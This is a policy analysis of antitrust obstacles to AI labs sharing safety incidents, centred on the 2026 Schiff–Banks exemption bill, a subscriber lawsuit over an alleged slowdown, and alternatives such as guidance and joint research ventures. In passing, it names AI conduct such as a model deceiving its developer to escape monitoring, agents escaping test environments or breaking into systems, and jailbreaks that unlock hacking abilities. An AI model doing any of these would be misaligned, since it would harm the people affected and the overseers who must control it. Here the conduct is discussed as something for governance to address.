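The federal government has become much more involved in AI safety in 2026, mostly through voluntary arrangements. In June, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to develop a framework for evaluating the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to New Kerala's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026). The order provides for a voluntary government review in the 30 days before a model's release. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

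On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and the headline of Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests they are not legally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed the accord but are not in the forum, and forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

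A utility needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and an airline needs the FAA's permission to fly passengers, but an AI lab can decline a voluntary test and still release its model.

The government has also used compulsion. Just Security reports that officials imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days because they were worried about the models' capabilities. Export controls can be severe, but they regulate who may receive a technology, not how a lab investigates a near miss. No inspector remained after the government lifted these controls.

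This difference weakens the labs' antitrust position in three ways. State commissions once set electricity prices, so a utility that learned of a competitor's broken reactor could not exploit the information by raising its prices. No commission would stop a lab from raising its prices. The labs also could not claim state action immunity, because no state official reviews what the forum's members exchange. Finally, the NRC and OSHA can punish a careless company, so its competitors don't have to. The labs have no such regulator, and they would risk a boycott claim if they disciplined a careless lab themselves.

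Government testing avoids one antitrust problem, because an agency can examine each lab's model separately without showing competitors the results. But the other labs learn nothing unless the agency shares what it learned. The FAA addresses this gap for airlines by sitting on the board that authorises ASIAS studies, but no official appears to have a similar place in the forum.

An antitrust enforcer may already attend the labs' meetings with the White House. Andrew Ferguson, whom Felstead identified in March as chair of the FTC, is a vice chair of the President's AI task force. His presence might make it awkward for the FTC to bring a case. Under *Socony*, a case against oil companies, it could not make the labs immune, and it would not stop a customer from suing.

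### Reporting duties and confidentiality

California and the European Union now require labs to report some incidents. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

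Under these laws, labs send information to governments, not to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns in an issue brief against confusing the two kinds of sharing, because the result may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The legal duties may still help a safety pool, as OSHA's rule helped chemical companies, because a lab that has investigated an incident for California has already done most of the work for a report to the forum.

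But many useful reports would fall outside these duties. California's definition includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an AI agent broke into a computer system but hurt nobody, the incident might not qualify. Airlines learn most from similar events, where something went wrong but the flight landed safely.

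California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. A lab that volunteers information to a federal agency can also rely on the exemption that protected INPO's reports in *Critical Mass*, though Meserole asked Congress for more clarity about when such information might become public. Neither protection covers the copies that labs send one another. If an OpenAI agent broke into a company's files, the company could sue and demand whatever OpenAI had told the forum about the break-in. Fear of such lawsuits kept hospitals from sharing reports of their errors until Congress made those reports privileged, and it may deter labs at least as much as antitrust law does.

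### Rivalry, reputation and a first common measure

Competition among the labs is intense. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that one overtook another on some test every week. He gave this as a reason for enforcers to hold back, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Unlike INPO's founders, the labs also have a competitive reason to be careful about what they share, since a competitor can act on a leaked release date within weeks.

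The labs share a reputation only partly, because customers can leave a lab that has had an accident. They have more in common politically. According to Claims Journal, the September cooperation was a response to growing public concern about the technology as a whole rather than one company's product.

Members of a pool must also count the same things in the same way. A terrain alarm means much the same at any airline, but one lab may record every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment while another records only the successful ones. Comparing their incident rates would then not show which agent was safer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to show how much designers of AI reporting systems must still decide, including how serious an event must be before a company has to report it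 and whether to collect near misses.

As a first step, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

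The scale would help labs fix the worst weaknesses first. Customers could also use it to compare products, and a lab whose model scored badly might then complain that its competitors had designed the scale. Public comments and independent assessors would make that complaint easier to answer.

### Does antitrust law deter the labs from sharing?

Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may prevent useful cooperation, even if the labs' fears are unfounded. This is plausible, because a lawyer who approves an exchange exposes the company to triple damages and gets little credit if the exchange prevents an accident.

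Just Security illustrates the deterrent with a researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects competitors' models too and wants to call a counterpart at another lab. The law depends so heavily on the facts that the company's lawyers cannot give blanket approval for such calls, and a busy researcher may drop the idea rather than wait for a review. According to the article, employees of leading labs often give this explanation off the record. Its authors advised the sponsors of a bill that would protect such sharing, so they have a stake in the argument, and outsiders cannot check the private remarks.

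The labs also have a good precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law should not block legitimate sharing. When Just Security wrote, they had issued no such statement on AI. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's Antitrust Division, said in April 2026 that it monitored cooperation among AI companies and was open to "creative solutions", which would give a cautious lawyer little reassurance.

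Sceptics reply that narrow safety sharing is already lawful and that the labs know it. The forum is their best evidence, since lawyers for six large companies helped define what its members could share. Lehane said in September that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

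Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November also opposed an exemption. But one of them accepted that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. A person can believe that the law permits safety sharing and still think that uncertainty about the law prevents some of it.

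The labs also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public. Antitrust law cannot explain why a company withholds information on its own, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Australia's government waited from June until September to learn about the Medicare breach, and no antitrust rule required the delay. Antitrust law also does not explain why SpaceXAI stays out of a forum that six of its competitors have joined. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

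Part of the disagreement arises because people use "safety cooperation" to mean very different things. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. They were discussing a slowdown, which could restrict output. Labs do not need a waiver to share a jailbreak with a competitor, even if they would need one to coordinate a slowdown.

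### What have lawyers stopped?

The best-documented case concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers collected without permission from a competitor's model. Meserole told the House subcommittee that such copying had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three labs were sharing information through the forum to detect these attempts. Two months later Meserole testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify copying, and that they had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

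This is good evidence of deterrence because the labs had a commercial reason to discuss copying. All of them lose customers to it, so a wish to keep secrets from one another does not easily explain why they avoided the subject. However, the testimony came from the head of an organisation that was asking for clearer guidance, and Meserole did not identify a specific proposal that a lawyer had rejected.

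The lawyers also had some reason for caution. Suppose a lab traces suspicious requests to 2,000 accounts. It can probably give the other labs the network addresses and let each decide whether to block them, much as the cement makers told one another which customers were behind on their payments. If the labs agreed to block every account on a common list, a customer listed by mistake could accuse them of a boycott. Joint limits on who may use a new model would slow copying further, but Just Security warns that a court might treat them as an illegal restriction of output.

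Other examples are weaker. Felstead suggests only that fear of regulators may have kept OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's unreleased models in 2025. Either company could have had commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest competitor. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical in which several labs want to give the government more than 30 days to test their models but fear falling behind if they do it alone. An agreement among them to wait longer would carry real antitrust risk because it would delay their products, but the article does not say that any lab has proposed one.

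There appears to be no public example of a lawyer stopping a lab from sending competitors an ordinary incident report, though such cases may exist, since legal advice is confidential. The labs could reduce the legal uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. But the forum could submit its standing rules for review once, as the electric power companies' research institute did before its members discussed security weaknesses. A lab could then report a new jailbreak under those rules on the day it was found.

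## Would a new exemption give AI labs the missing protection?

A bill before Congress would exempt AI labs from antitrust law when they share information about certain dangers. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies have pooled safety data for decades without such an exemption. The bill would also exempt some agreements to delay or limit AI models. It would not keep the labs' reports out of other lawsuits, and no official would supervise what they share.

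### The information clause

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. It covers the potential for six kinds of harm:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
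- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI makes it much harder for its developer, its users or a government to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of the harms above.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, which either creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

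Because the bill refers to potential harm, near misses would count. A report on an agent that escaped its test environment would probably qualify even if the agent did no damage. A report on a model that recommends wrong drug doses or rejects qualified job applicants probably would not qualify. Sharing such a report may well be lawful without the exemption, but a cautious lawyer might treat the bill's list as the limit of what labs can discuss.

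The information clause lets companies exchange information about these risks and lend one another staff, software and equipment. They must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, so only an insubstantial part of what they do may have another aim.

A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If a lab's security team learns that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the team should not tell the staff who plan the lab's releases. A lab without such controls would lose the exemption, but the lab that sent the warning in good faith would keep it.

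The clause does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. That would clearly rule out sharing the chlorine maker's repair cost. But the list omits production plans and release dates, which can be just as useful to a competitor. A lab that disclosed a release date would have to show that it did so for security.

### The delay clause

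Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if the agreement's only purpose was to reduce one of the six risks. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for an answer, whereas companies planning a large merger must usually give the government 30 days to examine it. The bill sets no limit on how long a restriction may last. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a product was delayed.

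The bill's ban on price fixing and boycotts applies only to the information clause. The sponsors may have done this because an agreement to limit who can use a model resembles a boycott, so a full ban might defeat the purpose of the delay clause. But the narrower ban could let labs get around it. Suppose several labs trace attempts to copy their models to 2,000 accounts. Under the information clause, they could share the list but could not agree to block everyone on it. They might still be able to block those accounts together by notifying the department of a joint limit on "use" under the delay clause.

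They would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, which should rule out most price fixing, but the bill's supporters overstate its safeguards. In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says the bill keeps protections against price fixing and market allocation "fully intact". The bill expressly keeps those protections only for information sharing.

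### Proof and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies must raise it after someone sues them and then show that they probably acted in good faith and for the required purpose. A judge could rarely settle a dispute about motives without examining emails and hearing witnesses, so a lab with a good defence might still face years of litigation.

Even with the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law. The court could grant an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. An administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that delaying American models would help China develop dangerous AI first. Proof that a delay had raised prices would not be enough to defeat the exemption.

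An earlier version gave enforcers more control. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and companies would have lost the exemption if either agency found them to be acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Attorney General to persuade a court. That makes the exemption more dependable for the labs but harder for the government to withdraw.

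Neither chamber appears to have acted on the July bill. The House version, H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the Judiciary Committee. Supporters had hoped to add an exemption to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year, but the provision appears not to have survived later negotiations.

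### How the bill compares with older protections

| Protection | Government's role beforehand | Who must prove the conditions | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill | None for sharing; receives notice of delays | The companies | No antitrust violation, but the Attorney General may still obtain an injunction |
| 1986 healthcare Act | None | The doctor who sues must disprove them | No damages, but injunctions remain possible |
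| Immunity for international airline alliances | Must approve the agreement and can withdraw approval | The airlines, when they apply | No antitrust liability for approved conduct |
| Business review letter | Reviews the plan and states its current intention | The applicants describe their plan | Does not stop private lawsuits |

The AI bill would protect labs only from antitrust claims, whereas the 1986 Act also shields hospital reviewers from damages for other claims, such as defamation. The AI bill would give stronger protection against antitrust claims, because exempt conduct would not violate antitrust law at all. But hospital reviewers have an easier defence, because courts presume that they met the Act's conditions and disregard their motives, while labs would have to prove their good faith.

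Airlines need official approval before they receive immunity, but under the AI bill no official would have to decide whether a delay was necessary. Labs could therefore respond quickly to a newly discovered danger, but the companies with the most to gain from a delay would also judge whether it was needed.

The sponsors say the bill follows the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The bill's information clause closely resembles that act, but the act does not permit competitors to delay their products together.

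The bill also lacks the protection that mattered most to hospitals, a privilege that keeps error reports out of malpractice suits. It would protect notices to the Justice Department from public records requests, but not the reports labs send one another. If an agent damaged a customer's systems, the customer could still demand the lab's account of the failure. Even if the exemption persuaded a lab's antitrust lawyer to approve a report, its litigation lawyer might still advise against writing it.

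### Why an agreement to slow down is different

The data-sharing bodies in the four older industries offer no precedent for the delay clause. INPO circulates reports of equipment failures, but the utilities have not used it to agree to close their reactors together. CAST's recommendations leave each airline free to do more, and members of CCPS and patient safety organizations decide for themselves how to use what they learn. When a whole industry has had to stop, the government has usually given the order, as it did for deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The closest private precedent is the car-pollution case, in which the government sued over an alleged agreement to delay.

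Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a court might condemn a joint pause under the per se rule. A pause is an agreement to stop developing or releasing products, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of illegal conduct. Even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case would make safety a difficult defence.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how the labs design it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each lab decides alone whether to stop, there is no agreement that could violate Section 1. If the labs sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high.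 In an intermediate version, each lab contracts separately with an auditor that can order a pause. Felstead considers this more defensible than a joint contract, but one lab's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

An effective pause needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Those features would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an agreement and its terms. A data pool avoids this problem, because a warning about a jailbreak is useful even if the lab that receives it promises nothing.

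Supporters of a pause argue that no lab can achieve much by stopping alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warned that stopping alone would only change which company was ahead. If Anthropic is right, an exemption for sharing information would not solve the problem, because the labs already know about the danger but lack assurance that their rivals will stop.

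### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers to all four services nationwide.

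The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

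The companies did not immediately comment, and no ruling appears to have followed. Their most obvious defence is that they never made an agreement. An executive can support a slowdown in principle without promising to delay a particular model, and the July statement asked the government to act. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 lab employees, that asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Competitors can legally lobby the government together, so the letter is weak evidence of a private deal.

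Even if the plaintiffs proved an agreement, they would still need to show that it harmed them. A court would have to estimate how much better a subscriber's chatbot would have been without the alleged slowdown. Antitrust damages are tripled, but there might be none if no lab had delayed anything.

The lawsuit nevertheless shows how quickly a public discussion of safety can lead to an antitrust claim. The bill would not have helped the companies if they had made the alleged agreement without notifying the Justice Department. An informal waiver from the administration would not have helped either. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but under *Socony*, officials cannot excuse private companies from the Sherman Act unless Congress has authorized them to.

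### The case for the bill

The sponsors' strongest case rests on evidence of foreign copying. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A copier could spread its requests across several American labs so that none of them saw anything unusual, but the labs might detect the copying if they compared how the accounts behaved.

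The same argument applies to accidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk. An exemption could also help governments and the public judge whether legal risk is why a lab stays silent.

This case is much stronger for the information clause than for the delay clause. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, and labs do not need to jointly halt training to catch spies. Google, which endorsed the bill, praised it for helping companies share threat information and develop standards, but did not mention delays.

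### The charge of "moat-digging"

The Trump administration has been hostile to the labs' request, calling it "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had described the waiver as narrow.

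Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made the argument in more detail on 15 September, in remarks he called his personal opinion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Regulations could keep new companies out of the market, and an exemption could let the established ones stop competing with one another. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

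Antimonopoly critics share this suspicion, although Hanley and Rao also offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. A pause can benefit a lab even if the danger is real. Rivals lose their chance to overtake the leader, and all the labs may save money on computing while customers pay the same subscription. The labs also hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a pause was necessary or just convenient.

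These objections are strong against the delay clause, which would rely heavily on the companies' account of their own motives, but weaker against the information clause. A new competitor loses nothing when two large labs warn each other about a jailbreak, although it could be at a disadvantage if they routinely excluded it from such warnings.

The "exclusive purpose" test might prevent abuse, but it could also make the delay clause useless to an honest lab. If an executive wrote in an email that a pause would reduce risk and save $5 billion, plaintiffs could argue that saving money was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose.

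### What the antitrust experts preferred

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts' preference for guidance over an exemption is therefore better evidence about the delay clause than about sharing incident reports. The survey also does not include the number of experts who held each view.

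One respondent feared that promising to allow as much restraint as safety required would lead agencies and courts to weigh safety against competition, contrary to the engineers' case. The same respondent preferred guidance to a statute because the agencies can revise guidance as the technology develops. Others thought Congress would write a poor exemption, and one suggested prompt business review letters or FTC advisory opinions. At least one respondent would accept an exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope".

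Agency guidance gives companies less certainty because the agencies can easily change it, as they did when they withdrew the safety zones in 2023. It also cannot stop a lawsuit like the one the four subscribers filed. It would help most with ordinary incident reports, which are probably lawful already, because the main obstacle to sharing them may be a cautious lawyer. It could help much less with a pause, since the agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

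### Guidance, joint research and supervision

The agencies could start with a statement on AI like the one they issued on cyberattacks in 2014. In it, they could say that they do not expect to challenge exchanges of jailbreaks, test methods and accounts of past failures, as long as labs leave out prices and release plans. Felstead also wants new guidelines on when a court might judge a pause under the rule of reason. The Frontier Model Forum could ask for a business review letter on its standing rules without waiting for this guidance.

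The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection for some joint work. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must apply the rule of reason to covered research ventures. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, they are liable only for the actual damage they cause. Members whose venture unlawfully cost customers $20 million would owe that amount plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages of $60 million plus legal costs.

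Labs could use the Act to develop a test for dangerous capabilities together. The Act also covers the exchange of research information, but a court might not consider a permanent pool of incident reports a research venture. It would almost certainly not cover a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. The agencies publish the names of a venture's members and its aims, so the public would know more about a venture than about a delay under the AI bill. In Lawfare, Felstead suggested that Congress could amend existing laws of this kind to protect safety work.

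The Act gives similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation must also balance the interests involved and offer fair procedures. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would therefore have to give other interests a real voice, and the three labs would still face triple damages for their own conduct.

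A supervised self-regulatory body, such as the one Thomas wants to model on FINRA, could do more than a data pool. If Congress gave the supervising agency the power to approve a temporary pause, an official would decide whether the evidence justified it and when it should end. This would answer much of the critics' concern about self-interest if the agency had enough technical staff to question the labs' claims. But the approval process would be slower than the bill's system of notices.

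Miller argues that existing legal routes offer labs different degrees of protection and oversight. The Defense Production Act, which protects members of the government's nuclear fuel consortium, could provide supervision without a new statute, but only if the administration wanted a similar agreement for the labs.

Congress could also require labs to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring with one another, but thinks it is unlikely to pass soon. The law would also bind labs that refused to join a voluntary pause, though not foreign labs. In September, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, saying strong rules would bankrupt the companies.
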